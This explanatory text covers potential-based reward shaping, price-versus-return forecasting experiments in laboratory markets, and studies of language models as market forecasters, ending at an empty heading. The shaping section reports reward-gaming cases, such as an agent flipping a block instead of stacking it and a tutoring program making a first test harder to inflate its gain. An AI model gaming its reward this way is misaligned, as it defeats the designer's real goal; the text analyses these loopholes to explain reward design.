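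*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), a study of humanoid robots, contrasts direct rewards, which depend on the current value of a score, with potential-based rewards for improving it. The word "improving" leaves out the discount factor, g. A plain change in potential equals the potential-based reward, F, plus (1 − g) times the new potential, so when g is 0.9, an agent rewarded for plain changes also earns a tenth of the new potential at each step. This does not change which behaviour earns more in the table, where finishing still beats hovering by 3.7 to 1. But if the goal were worth only 0.5, hovering would earn more than finishing, 1 compared with 0.55. With F, finishing would earn 0.45 and hovering 0.

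### Why other bonuses carry no guarantee

Ng and colleagues also proved that the form is necessary, in the sense that any other added reward may produce worse policies unless the designer knows more about the task.

Suppose a task has two routes from state A to its end, one direct and one through B. If the potential Φ is 0 at the end, potential-based shaping adds a bonus of −Φ(A) on the direct route. On the route through B, it adds gΦ(B) − Φ(A) for the first step and −gΦ(B) for the second, which also totals −Φ(A).

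Conversely, if a bonus rule always gives the two routes the same total, whatever A and B are, then it is potential-based shaping, with each state's potential equal to minus the bonus for ending the task from there. Under any other rule, one route earns a larger bonus for some choice of A and B. If the difference is 1, then in a task whose own rewards favour the other route by 0.5, the bonus makes the agent choose the wrong route.

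Rewarding only gains fails this test. Ending the task directly from S earns no bonus, while passing through N first earns a bonus of 1. If the task itself gives a reward of 4 for ending by either route, then without the bonus the direct route is worth 4 and the detour is worth 3.6, because the detour takes an extra step. The bonus raises the detour's value to 4.6, which makes it the better route.

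This argument assumes that we can choose any task. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* likewise say that the result assumes one can pick the transition probabilities arbitrarily. In a particular task, a bonus of another form may also leave the best behaviour unchanged, as the bonus for gains does in the three-state task when the goal is worth 5.

Added rewards that are not potential-based may still help a great deal. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models write reward functions for agents in small grid worlds, without requiring them to be potential-based. In one world, the agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. It succeeded 2.3 percent of the time without added rewards and 97.6 percent of the time after a language model had revised the reward function using feedback from training. In another world, the agent had to get past lava.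 Reward functions written in a single attempt reduced its success rate from 64 to 38 percent, although results varied widely between training runs.

Wang and colleagues found that bonuses accumulating was one of the two main ways these reward functions failed. Giving a bonus only once prevents accumulation, but they point out that even a single bonus can change which route is best. Repeating a bonus at every step is worse because it can encourage the agent to delay finishing.

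### When changes and levels are the same objective

So far, the progress reward has been added to some other reward, but designers also use progress as the entire reward, for instance when they want an agent to raise a score. Potential-based shaping does not work for this, because if F is the only reward, every policy has the same return, −Φ₀, and there is nothing to learn. The designer has to reward the level or the plain change instead, and in a task that never ends these are nearly the same.

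Let L be the discounted sum of the levels the agent reaches, and D the discounted sum of its changes:

L = Φ₁ + gΦ₂ + g²Φ₃ + …

D = (Φ₁ − Φ₀) + g(Φ₂ − Φ₁) + g²(Φ₃ − Φ₂) + …

The terms with a plus sign in D add up to L. The terms with a minus sign are Φ₀ + gΦ₁ + g²Φ₂ + …, which is Φ₀ + gL. Subtracting gives:

D = (1 − g)L − Φ₀

For hovering at N, L is 10 and Φ₀ is 0, so D is 0.1 × 10 = 1, as in the table. Because g and Φ₀ are the same for every policy, the policy with the highest L also has the highest D.

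An agent rewarded for changes in level still has a reason to stay at a level of 3. It gets nothing for staying, but it would lose 3 by dropping to 0. An agent rewarded for the level itself would lose 3 at every future step by dropping, which totals 30 at a discount factor of 0.9. The second loss is ten times the first, the same ratio as for all the other totals.

That factor matters when there is a second reward. Suppose reaching the goal earns 4. Hovering at N earns 10 if the agent is rewarded for levels but only 1 if it is rewarded for changes, so it hovers in the first case and finishes in the second. A designer who replaces levels with changes and adjusts nothing else cuts the weight of the progress reward by a factor of ten, or by a hundred if the discount factor is 0.99.

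### Where the equivalence fails

#### Tasks that end

If a task ends after T steps, the cancellation leaves an extra term:

D = (1 − g)L + gᵀΦ_T − Φ₀

Here Φ_T is the level at the end. The extra term is the reward, at the reduced scale, that the agent would have received by staying at its final level forever. When the task ends, an agent rewarded for changes keeps what it has gained, while one rewarded for levels loses all later rewards.

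Suppose an agent at level 0 can either move to level 1 and stay there forever, or move to level 2, which ends the task. If the reward is the level itself, the agent earns 10 by staying and 2 by ending the task. If the reward is the change in level, it earns 1 by staying and 2 by ending the task. The agent therefore prefers to stay under the first reward and to end the task under the second, although both rewards use the same score.

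Negative levels cause the opposite problem. Suppose a robot is 5 metres from a door and moves 1 metre per step, its level is minus the distance, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. If its reward is the level, walking to the door gives −4 − 2.7 − 1.62 − 0.73, or about −9.05 in total. Ending the task by crashing where it stands gives only −5, so crashing is better. If its reward is the change in level instead, walking gives about 4.1 and crashing gives 0.

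#### Gains without losses

A reward for gains alone equals half the change plus half the absolute value of the change. The second term rewards movement in either direction, which makes cycling worthwhile.

An agent that is rewarded for gains but not penalised for losses can collect reward without moving if its score is noisy. Suppose the true level is constant, but each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between consecutive measurements then has a standard deviation of 1.41. These differences average out to zero if losses count too, but if only gains count, the agent receives an average reward of 0.56 per step.

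One fix is to reward the agent only when it exceeds its previous best, so that repeating a climb earns nothing. But the agent then has no reason to stay at that level once it has reached it, and it needs its previous best as an input to know what reward it can still earn.

#### Caps

Engineers sometimes clip rewards to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, to keep training stable. With clipping, an agent rewarded for progress can get more reward by repeatedly climbing slowly and falling quickly than by climbing once and staying at the top. If it climbs from 0 to 5 one unit at a time, it receives a reward of 1 on each of five steps. If it then drops back to 0 in a single step, clipping changes the reward for that step from −5 to −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, repeating this cycle forever gives a total discounted reward of about 7.5, while climbing to 5 and staying there gives 4.1.

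A limit on the total has a different effect. In Andre and Teller's kicking score, the limit stopped players from collecting credit indefinitely, but a player who had reached it gained nothing from kicking better.

#### A starting level the agent can lower

The formula subtracts Φ₀, which is harmless only if the agent can't influence it. Suppose a tutoring program sets a pupil's first test, and its reward is the pupil's last test score minus the first. A pupil who would score 50 on a fair first test scores 70 on the last, so the reward is 20. If the program sets a harder first test on which the pupil scores 30, the reward is 40 for the same teaching. A program rewarded for the final score would gain nothing by making the first test harder.

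The trick depends on when measurement starts. If the pupil's score had been recorded before the program made its first choice, the drop to 30 would have reduced the program's reward by 20, and the later rise would only have made up for that loss.

Andre and Teller's score for nearness also used a starting level. It was a player's distance from the ball divided by its initial distance, and lower scores were better. A player that started 40 metres away and got to within 4 metres scored 0.1, while one that started 10 metres away and got equally close scored 0.4. Players that could choose their starting positions could therefore have improved their scores by starting farther from the ball. The evolved programs could only turn, run and kick (or grab the ball, in the goalkeeper's case), so they had little chance to do this.

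Potential-based shaping has the same weakness, because it too subtracts the potential of the starting state. The theorem compares policies that start in the same state. If an agent could choose its starting state, shaping would give it a reason to prefer one with a low potential.

### Conditions on the potential

In a task that ends, the shaping rewards add up to gᵀΦ_T − Φ₀, so the agent receives a bonus that depends on where and when it stops. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) cites Grześ (2017) for the remedy of giving every state that ends the task a potential of zero.

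A designer can easily break this rule by accident. Suppose the goal in the three-state task is worth 0.5 and the agent can also leave from N through an exit that earns nothing. The exit is as close to the goal as N is, so the designer might give it a potential of 1. Leaving through the exit then earns 0.9 for reaching N and 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 for the last step, a discounted total of 0.81. Going to the goal earns only 0.45, so the agent would take the exit. If the exit's potential were 0, leaving through it would earn a total of 0 and the agent would go to the goal.

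The rule can be looser without discounting. Klassen's row of states has a potential of 9 at the goal, but this doesn't change the best behaviour because there is only one ending and the bonus is the same whenever the agent reaches it. The undiscounted version of the theorem requires every policy to reach the end eventually, since total rewards might otherwise be infinite.

Designers may also want to improve a potential while the agent is still learning, as Müller and Kudenko do with one learned from images. They cite Devlin and Kudenko (2012), who showed that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes over time. The proof works as long as the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state equals the amount credited when it arrived.

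Suppose the agent reaches N while its potential is 1, and the designer raises it to 3 before the agent moves on. If the last step subtracts 3, the total reward for finishing is 0.9 + 0.9 × (4 − 3) = 1.8 instead of 3.6. If it subtracts the original 1, the total stays at 3.6. Müller and Kudenko recalculate the shaping rewards for all stored experience whenever they update the potential, so the same version is added on entering a state and subtracted on leaving it. Wang and colleagues point out that bonuses that vary over time without this structure are not guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged.

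Müller and Kudenko also keep the potential below the reward for reaching the goal. In their experiments, the goal is worth 1 and the potential never exceeds 0.9. This limit doesn't change which policy is best, but it can help learning. If N had a potential of 5 in the original three-state task, moving there would earn 4.5 and the final step would earn 4 − 5 = −1. Finishing would still be worth 3.6. But waiting at N would earn −0.5 per step, so an agent that hasn't yet learned to look ahead would be penalised more for reaching the goal than for putting it off.

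### Shaping as a set of initial guesses

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the total reward that each action in each state will bring, called a Q-value. After each step, the learner moves its old estimate part of the way towards the sum of the reward it just received and the discounted estimate for the best action in the new state.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One receives shaping rewards, while the other receives none but starts with estimates that are higher by each state's potential. He proved that both make the same updates throughout learning.

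The first move in the three-state task, from S to N, shows why. If the shaped learner's estimates all start at zero, it receives 0.9 for the move, so its estimate was 0.9 too low. The other learner receives nothing, but its estimate for N is already 1. Its new estimate for the move is 0.9 × 1, so its old one was also 0.9 too low. Its estimates therefore always exceed the shaped learner's by the potential of the state. This excess is the same for every action in a state, so a learner that chooses by comparing the actions' values behaves the same either way.

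A potential is therefore a set of guesses about how good each state is, and experience gradually corrects them. This is also why the potential must be zero where a task ends. No reward can be earned after the end, so any other guess would be wrong, and the learner could never correct it because it takes no further steps from there.

### Good guesses, bad guesses and the wrong reward

How much shaping speeds up learning depends on how good the guesses are. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. In the three-state task, these values are 3.6 for S, 4 for N and 0 for G. With this potential, moving from S to N earns 0.9 × 4 − 3.6 = 0, and moving from N to G earns 4 − 4 = 0. Waiting at N earns −0.4 and going back to S earns −0.76. The agent can find the best policy by looking one step ahead and avoiding any move with a negative reward. But a designer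 who knew these values would already have solved the task.

In practice, designers use rough estimates for the potential. Ng and colleagues tested a grid in which an agent tries to move from one corner to the opposite one. Each step gives a reward of -1, and a move goes in the intended direction 80 percent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. An attempted step towards the goal therefore gains about 0.8 squares, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They also tried half this potential, and a harder grid where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order. They report that such potentials can substantially reduce learning time.

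A bad potential can slow learning. If S had a potential of 1 and N had 0, the agent would lose 1 for stepping towards the goal and only 0.1 for waiting at S. Finishing would still be the best policy, but an agent that explores little might take a long time to find it. Müller and Kudenko accept this risk when they use a small, inexpensive model to judge images. The model's mistakes reduce the gain in learning speed but don't change the best policy. Using the same judgements directly as rewards could teach the agent the wrong behaviour.

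Keeping the best policy unchanged isn't always an advantage, either. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) describes research showing that a designer can get better results from an agent with limited abilities by giving it goals that differ from the designer's own. An agent that can only plan a few steps ahead may never find the best policy, so a reward that changes which policy is best could still help it do better at the original task.

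The theorem also implies that potential-based shaping preserves any mistakes in the original reward. DeepMind (2020) describes an agent that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's underside. It turned the red block upside down, which raised the underside without any stacking. Potential-based shaping would have left this policy as good as before. Rewarding the change in height wouldn't have helped either, because turning the block over produces the same rise.

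## Laboratory markets in which people forecast prices or returns

People forecast differently when asked for a price than when asked for a return, even though either can express the same forecast. Psychologists and economists first studied this with price series that the forecasts could not affect. Economists then built small markets in which participants' forecasts set the price, so differences in how people forecast could affect the market.

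### Forecasting a series that nobody can move

In *Framing Effects in Stock Market Forecasts* (2005), Glaser, Langer and colleagues gave a questionnaire to about 250 students at two German universities. Each student saw seven stock market series, and half forecast a future price for each series while the other half forecast a return. Students who forecast returns expected larger gains than those who forecast prices when a series had been rising, and lower returns when it had been falling. Forecasting returns therefore strengthened trend extrapolation, though less so among students with more financial education.

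The students also gave a range for each forecast. Glaser, Langer and colleagues (2008) report in *Scale dependence of overconfidence in stock market volatility forecasts* that these ranges implied too little volatility for both prices and returns, especially for returns.

One explanation comes from the psychologist Paul Andreassen, who suggested that people forecast whatever seems typical of the numbers they are thinking about. Suppose a share has cost 60, 62, 65, 68 and 70. A typical price is 65, so someone thinking in prices may expect a fall. The returns were 3.3, 4.8, 4.6 and 2.9 percent, so someone thinking in returns may expect another rise of about 4 percent, to 72.8. The forecasts will differ even if people just repeat the last number they saw, because the last price gives a forecast of 70 and the last return gives 72.1.

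*Thinking about Prices versus Thinking about Returns in Financial Markets* (Glaser, Iliewa and Weber, 2016; final version 2019) varied the chart as well as the question. In two laboratory studies, some students saw a line chart of past prices and others a bar chart of past returns. Within each group, some forecast next month's price and others next month's return. Each chart showed twelve months of simulated data, drawn from a distribution with an average monthly return of either +1.4 or −1.4 percent. Each simulated series was shown to one student in each of the four resulting groups, so chance patterns in the data couldn't explain a difference between the groups.

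In a third study, finance professionals forecast the DAX, the German share index, one month ahead. They used their normal sources of information, so only the question varied. The table shows how the question affected the monthly return they expected, in percentage points.

| Participants | Payment | Effect of asking for returns | Effect of showing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 179 students | Fixed | +2.4 | −1.7 |
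| 169 students | Depended on accuracy | +1.9 | −1.0 |
| 212 professionals | None | +1.1 | Not tested |

These effects are large for series that moved by an average of 1.4 percent a month. All are statistically significant except the −1.0, which narrowly misses the usual threshold.

Students who expected a fall might have forgotten to type the minus sign, which would raise the average return forecast without affecting the price forecasts. Glaser, Iliewa and Weber could check this because the 169 students had also said whether they expected a rise or a fall. Leaving out the 3.9 percent of forecasts that contradicted this answer made no real difference to the results.

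The survey of professionals had a similar weakness. In *Expert Forecasts*, an earlier account of the same survey, Glaser and Iliewa (2014) note that professionals usually take "return" to mean an annual figure. The question therefore included the words "monthly percentage change", but anyone who overlooked them would have given too high a number. When the professionals forecast a full year ahead, those who forecast returns were only 1.8 points more optimistic than those who forecast prices, a difference that was not quite significant.

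The professionals showed the effect despite decades of experience, but students who tended to check their first impressions were less affected. Glaser, Iliewa and Weber measured this tendency in the students with a seven-question test in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. Each additional correct answer reduced the effect of asking for returns by 26 percent among students on fixed pay and by 56 percent among those paid for accuracy. Scores on a separate test of mathematical skill made no significant difference.

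### Stronger trends or higher hopes

Both research groups found that people are more optimistic about a rising share when they forecast its return instead of its price, but their results for falling shares differ. In the questionnaire, asking for returns made forecasts for falling shares more pessimistic. In the later studies, it made forecasts more optimistic overall, and Glaser, Iliewa and Weber found no significant difference between charts that had risen over the year and charts that had fallen.

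They suggest that the designs may explain the disagreement, because the questionnaire used real price histories and sometimes named the shares. A student who recognises a company may forecast from what they know about it. In the later studies, the effects came mainly from participants whose chart and question were in different formats, which suggests that some of the bias arises when people convert between the two.

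The evidence on charts is also divided, according to *Forecasting returns instead of prices exacerbates financial bubbles* (Hanaki, Hommes and colleagues, 2023). In 1988, Andreassen had participants trade an artificial share. Those who saw prices were more likely to act as if they expected past movements to reverse than those who saw returns. In a 2019 experiment by Huber and Huber, people who saw returns made more extreme forecasts for the next five years. Both results suggest that showing returns encourages people to extrapolate. However, Glaser, Iliewa and Weber found that showing returns lowers forecasts, and in 2007 Diacon and Hasseldine found no significant effect on investment decisions.

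The type of chart may also change how risky an investment looks. Huber and Huber's participants saw considerably more risk in return charts than in price charts, according to Martin (2024), a master's thesis written to test this finding. *Volatility Shocks and Investment Behavior* (Huber, Huber and Kirchler, 2021) compared the two chart types among finance professionals and students who faced sudden changes in volatility.

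Stronger extrapolation and general optimism are both errors in an individual's forecasts, but they would affect a market price differently. Extrapolation would exaggerate both rises and falls, while optimism would push the price up.

### Six students and a pension fund

Hanaki and colleagues tested the two formats in markets with expectation feedback. They recruited 504 students at the University of Amsterdam between 2017 and 2022 and put them in 84 markets of six. Each student advised a pension fund by forecasting a risky asset for 50 periods. A higher forecast made the fund buy more of the asset, which raised its price. The students knew this much, but not the formula that set the price:

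price = 66 + (average forecast − 66) / 1.05 + random shock

The asset's fundamental value, the price its income justifies, is 66 throughout. The interest rate is 5 percent, so if the average forecast is 76, the price is 66 + 10/1.05 = 75.5, and the forecasts nearly come true. If everyone forecasts 66, the price stays close to 66, because the shocks have a standard deviation of only 0.5.

As in the earlier laboratory studies, some students saw past prices and others past returns, and some forecast prices and others returns.

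| | Forecast prices | Forecast returns |
|---|---|---|
| Saw past prices | 22 markets | 19 markets |
| Saw past returns | 23 markets | 20 markets |

Every market used the same pricing formula and shocks. The incentives were also the same, because payment in both formats depended on the error as a percentage of the last price. A perfect forecast earned 1,300 points, or 50 cents, and a forecast off by 4 percent or more earned nothing. Including a 5-euro show-up fee, a student could earn at most 30 euros, and most earned between 23.50 and 28 euros.

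The price started at 50, so it had to rise to reach the fundamental value of 66. It stayed within 10 percent of that value for at least 40 consecutive periods in 14 of the 45 markets in which students forecast prices, but in only 4 of the 39 markets in which they forecast returns.

Hanaki and colleagues then calculated six measures of instability for each market, leaving out the first ten periods to give the students time to learn. The table shows the median market in each group.

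| Measure | Price forecasts | Return forecasts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of log returns | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.046 |
| Standard deviation of the price | 4.94 | 5.35 | 0.053 |
| Width of the middle half of prices | 6.12 | 9.78 | 0.024 |
| Median size of a return | 1.00% | 1.81% | 0.002 |
| Average distance from 66 | 7.01% | 8.53% | 0.008 |
| Average amount above 66 | 5.35% | 6.23% | 0.019 |

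The median market was calmer on all six measures when students forecast prices. The p-values come from Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which compare whole distributions by finding the largest gap between the two groups in the share of markets below any given value. Five of the six results are significant at the 5 percent level. Two, the median size of a return and the average distance from 66, remain significant after a strict correction for running six tests.

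None of the six measures differed significantly between students who saw a chart of past prices and students who saw a chart of past returns. Hanaki and colleagues point out that every student also saw the latest price, so those with return charts could have written the prices down. Students may also have converted whatever they saw into the variable they had to forecast.

### One extra zero

When Hanaki and colleagues used a regression to compare averages, the result changed direction. The price-forecasting markets were less stable on average than the return-forecasting markets on all six measures. Only the difference in the standard deviation of log returns was significant, and it contradicted the researchers' hypothesis.

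The medians and averages disagree because forecasting prices produced both more calm markets and more wildly unstable ones. A few extreme markets can raise an average a great deal without affecting the median. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests did not detect these extreme markets either, because Hanaki and colleagues ran the tests in one direction only, to check whether price forecasts were more stable.

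Many of the extreme markets contained a forecast far from all the others. Hanaki and colleagues call a forecast an outlier if it differs from the median forecast in its market by more than 50 percent. Only 112 forecasts, about 0.4 percent of the total, were outliers, but they occurred in 22 of the 45 price-forecasting markets and 7 of the 39 return-forecasting markets. Some students were probably experimenting with extreme numbers, and others had mistyped.

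A typing error usually distorts the market price more when students forecast prices than when they forecast returns. Suppose the last price was 70 and all six students expect a rise of 2 percent, to 71.4. Without errors, the new price is 71.1. If one student forecasting prices types 714 by mistake, the average forecast is 178.5 and the market price jumps to 173.1. If one student forecasting returns types 20 instead of 2, that forecast corresponds to a price of 84 and the market price is 73.1. The software accepted price forecasts of up to 1,000 but return forecasts of only up to 300 percent, which corresponds to a price of 280 when the last price was 70.

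The disturbance can last for the rest of the experiment. If everyone responded to the jump by forecasting no further change, the distance from 66 would shrink by about 5 percent per period. The price would take 58 periods to return to within 10 percent of 66, and the experiment lasted only 50.

Hanaki and colleagues repeated the analysis without the outlier markets, leaving 23 price-forecasting and 32 return-forecasting markets. The distributions differed significantly on all six measures (p ≤ 0.001). The averages now agreed with the medians, and four of the six differences in the regression were significant. For example, the middle half of prices spanned a range 4.7 narrower when students forecast prices than when they forecast returns.

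This comparison is less reliable than the first because the format influenced which markets had outliers. With those markets removed, the two groups may no longer be alike. If students who type wild numbers also forecast erratically at other times, the exclusion removed more of them from the price-forecasting group. The definition of an outlier also treats the same typing mistake differently in the two formats. In the example above, the mistyped price of 714 is an outlier, but the mistyped return gives a forecast of 84, only 18 percent above the median, so that market stays in the sample.

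Because the remaining sample was unbalanced, Hanaki and colleagues also split each of the four groups into a calmer and a more unstable half. Among the calmer halves, price-forecasting markets were significantly more stable on every measure. Among the more unstable halves, they had no such advantage, and the standard deviation of their log returns was again significantly higher.

Leaving out the outliers makes sense when studying beliefs, because they are poor evidence of how people think about prices and returns. But someone designing a system that collects forecasts has to deal with typing errors. The designer could ask people to confirm any number far from the last price, or use the median forecast instead of the average. Hanaki and colleagues considered the median but rejected it because it would not fit the pricing model.

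### Markets with a free choice of format

Investors can often choose between prices and returns, so Hanaki and colleagues ran another 17 markets with 102 students in 2022. In every period, each student could look at past prices or past returns and forecast either one.

Students forecast prices and returns about equally often, with prices making up 50.4 percent of forecasts over the last 40 periods. Over the same periods, 58 percent of the students never switched. They preferred to keep the chart and the forecast in the same format, and did so about 80 percent of the time.

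These markets were not systematically more or less stable than the others. Ten of the 17 contained an outlier. When Hanaki and colleagues left these out, the markets with free choice had smaller price movements than those where students saw and forecast returns, but their prices strayed further from 66 than in the markets where students saw and forecast prices. With so few markets, and both kinds of forecaster in the same market, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the format.

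### How extrapolation turns a small shock into a swing

Suppose that every student forecasts the last price plus g times the last change:

forecast = last price + g × (last price − the price before it)

If g is 0, this is the no-change forecast. If g is 1, the students expect the latest movement to repeat in full. Let d be the distance of the price from 66, and ignore the random shocks. Putting the rule into the pricing formula gives:

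d(t) = [(1 + g) × d(t−1) − g × d(t−2)] / 1.05

Suppose the price has been steady at 66 and a single shock lifts it to 67. The table shows how far the price is from 66 in later periods.

| Periods after the shock | g = 0 | g = 0.5 | g = 0.9 | g = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 1.37 | 3.07 | 5.06 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.55 | 4.16 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.29 | −0.98 | −7.32 |
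| 30 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 3.47 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.10 | −15.00 |

With g at 0.5, the price first moves further from 66 and then returns to it without crossing. By period 20 it is closer to 66 than it would be with no extrapolation, because the students also extrapolate the fall. With g at 0.9, the price swings above and below 66 by smaller and smaller amounts, while at 1.1 the swings grow.

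The threshold is 1.05. When g is between about 0.64 and 1.56, the price oscillates, and the size of the swings changes each period by a factor equal to the square root of g/1.05, so the swings shrink if g is below 1.05. When g is 0.9, the factor is 0.926, and after a full cycle of about 29 periods the swings are a tenth as large. When g is 1.1, the factor is 1.024, and the swings nearly double each cycle.

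The forecasting format can move people towards this threshold even if their habits stay the same. A student who always repeats the last number has a g of 0 when forecasting prices, but a g of 1 plus the last return when forecasting returns. For example, after a rise from 100 to 103, repeating the return of 3 percent gives a forecast of 106.09, which is 103 plus 1.03 times the last change of 3. This habit is therefore harmless in the price format but leaves the market close to instability in the return format. If the price has just risen by more than 5 percent, repeating the return gives a g above 1.05.

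Real students don't all follow one rule, so Hanaki and colleagues also estimated a rule for each student from that student's forecasts. Students who forecast returns extrapolated past price changes more strongly than those who forecast prices, as in the 2005 questionnaire.

The general optimism that Glaser, Iliewa and Weber found would also have kept the price above its fundamental value. If everyone forecast the last price plus 2 percent, the price would climb to 110 and stay there, because a forecast of 112.2, which is 2 percent above 110, produces a price of 110. Even the professionals' 1.1 points of extra optimism would be enough to hold the price at 84.6, 28 percent above the fundamental value.

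Prices in the median return-forecasting market averaged only 6.2 percent above 66, compared with 5.4 percent for price forecasts, so the students can't have sustained a bias of that size. They saw how wrong they had been after every period and could correct it. Extrapolation is harder to unlearn from such feedback, because during a long rise people who extrapolate are nearly right in every period, as their own forecasts keep the price rising.

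### From student markets to stock markets

The experiment had 504 participants, but the six students in each market influenced one another, so it provides only 84 independent observations. That is enough to detect a difference between typical markets, but too few to estimate precisely how often extreme markets occur.

The threshold for g also depends on the strength of the feedback. If the price moved by only 0.7 for each 1 that the average forecast moved, the threshold would rise from 1.05 to 1/0.7, or 1.43. Hanaki and colleagues report that in earlier experiments with feedback of about 0.7 or less, prices quickly converged to the fundamental value. In their pricing model, feedback of 0.7 would require an interest rate of about 43 percent, so they consider the stronger feedback more realistic.

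Real markets have many more than six forecasters, so a single typing error matters less. If 99 people forecast 71.4 and one types 714, the price rises to 77.3, compared with 173.1 with six forecasters. Extrapolation doesn't average out this way if most people do it. Hanaki and colleagues cite experiments with groups of up to 100 people in which the markets behaved much like those with six.

The students never traded, since the pension funds bought and sold automatically. Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz found in 2017 that bubbles also appear when participants trade for themselves, although their experiment didn't compare the two formats. Nor is the effect of the question limited to students, since it also appeared among the professionals who forecast the DAX. But Glaser and Iliewa note that those professionals strongly prefer to forecast price levels, so a market in which everyone forecasts returns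 may be rare. (Researchers have also run markets of this kind with language models as the forecasters.)

Hanaki and colleagues conclude that regulation steering investors towards thinking about prices would make markets more stable. This fits the typical market in their experiment, but not the average over all markets. Regulators also have more control over charts than over what investors try to forecast. Until 2018, for example, European Union rules required investment funds to show their past performance as a bar chart of returns. The chart alone had no effect in the experiment, but it might still have an indirect one, because students who could choose what to forecast usually chose the variable shown in their chart.

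The fundamental value in these markets also never changed, which favours people who expect prices to return to their old level. If it suddenly rose from 66 to 90 and everyone kept forecasting 66, the price would be 90 − 24/1.05 = 67.1, barely above the old value. Forecasters who extrapolated would speed up the adjustment once the price began to rise, although they might then overshoot. In 2012, Bao and colleagues ran markets with the same kind of pricing formula in which the fundamental value moved from 56 to 41 and then to 62. Their participants forecast only prices, so the experiment didn't test whether people forecasting returns would have adjusted faster.

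## Language models as forecasters and traders in experimental markets

A language model can take a student's place in a laboratory market. Researchers send it the instructions and past prices as text, and it replies with a forecast. In four studies of such markets, researchers asked the models for price forecasts but not return forecasts, so the studies can't compare the two as Hanaki and colleagues did with students. They still give evidence on how strongly models extrapolate and when extrapolation destabilises a market.

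### Positive and negative feedback

Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, reran a 2009 experiment in which six people forecast the next price for 50 periods. Some markets had positive feedback and others negative:

- positive: price = 20/21 × (average forecast + 3) + random shock
- negative: price = 20/21 × (123 − average forecast) + random shock

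In both markets, the price stays near 60 if everyone forecasts 60. The positive feedback is as strong as in the student markets, since 20/21 equals 1/1.05.

Six copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 replaced the people. Each copy saw all past prices, its own past forecasts, and instructions that described the kind of feedback. It had to write out its reasoning before giving a price.

| Forecasters | Positive feedback | Negative feedback |
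|---|---|---|
| People | Swings around 60, which sometimes died out | Settled within about 10 periods |
| GPT-3.5 | Large, slower swings that didn't die out | Settled after about 25 periods |
| GPT-4 | Settled quickly, slightly above 60 | Settled after 10 to 15 periods |

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also estimated how much of the latest price change each forecaster expected to continue. With positive feedback, people averaged 0.67, GPT-4 came close, and GPT-3.5 exceeded it. With negative feedback, both people and models hardly extrapolated.

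Extrapolation is much more harmful under negative feedback than under positive feedback. Suppose a shock lifts the price from 60 to 61 in a market with negative feedback. If everyone forecasts no change, the next three prices are 59.0, 60.9 and 59.1, and the swings slowly fade. If everyone expects the last change to repeat, the prices are 58.1, 64.6 and 49.5. With this formula, the swings grow whenever forecasters expect more than 2.5 percent of the last change to continue, compared with 105 percent under positive feedback. If asking models for returns made them forecast that the last change would repeat, it would be most harmful in markets with negative feedback.

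### Fifteen models in a bubble market

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) used a market with positive feedback in which human participants had produced large bubbles in an experiment by Hommes and colleagues (2008). Six copies of one model forecast the price for 50 periods. They saw past prices, their own forecasts and earnings, the average dividend of 3 and the interest rate of 5 percent, but not the pricing formula. The fundamental value was 3/0.05 = 60, and forecasts could not exceed 1,000.

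The pricing formula is the same as in the positive feedback market above, apart from the shocks, but participants must forecast further ahead. They forecast the price in period 8, for example, knowing prices only up to period 6. Someone who expects 0.67 of the last change to continue in each period must now add it twice, for a total of 1.34 times the last change. If everyone did this, the swings would grow by 13 percent per period, whereas the same habit with a one-period forecast would make them shrink by 20 percent per period.

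Saxena and colleagues define a bubble as a price that stays above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods. The table shows nine of the 15 models, along with the original human markets.

| Forecasters | Markets | Markets with a bubble | Average price relative to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | +617% |
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 100% | +608% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | +325% |
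| People | 6 | 83% | +240% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | +212% |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | +142% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 0% | +26% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | +1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 0% | 0% |

Five models formed bubbles. Seven others did not, but most of their copies made biased forecasts. The remaining three, GPT-5 Mini and two versions of Google's Gemini, kept the price at or very near 60.

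Saxena and colleagues find that bubbles came from models of middling ability that extrapolated trends aggressively. Weaker models mostly extrapolated too little to produce them, while the strongest models predicted the fundamental value. Some of the stronger models may have memorized the experiment in training. When shown the instructions, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash could all name the original paper. But none of the models guessed how high the bubbles had risen, and o3 still formed bubbles.

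A model that forecasts 60 in a market of its own copies may forecast differently alongside other models. When one copy of Gemini-3-Flash joined five copies of Qwen3-14B, it first forecast 60 and then switched to following the trend. The switch made sense because a forecast of 60 earns nothing when the price is 500. Gemini-3-Flash earned an average of 536 points per period, out of a possible 1,300, while GPT-5 Mini earned 320 in the same position. Bubbles rose and burst faster with Gemini-3-Flash in the market, and rose more slowly with GPT-5 Mini.

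In another market, Saxena and colleagues combined six different models, only two of which formed bubbles on their own. About half of the 50 runs produced a bubble, in some cases after 25 calm periods.

### Markets in which models trade

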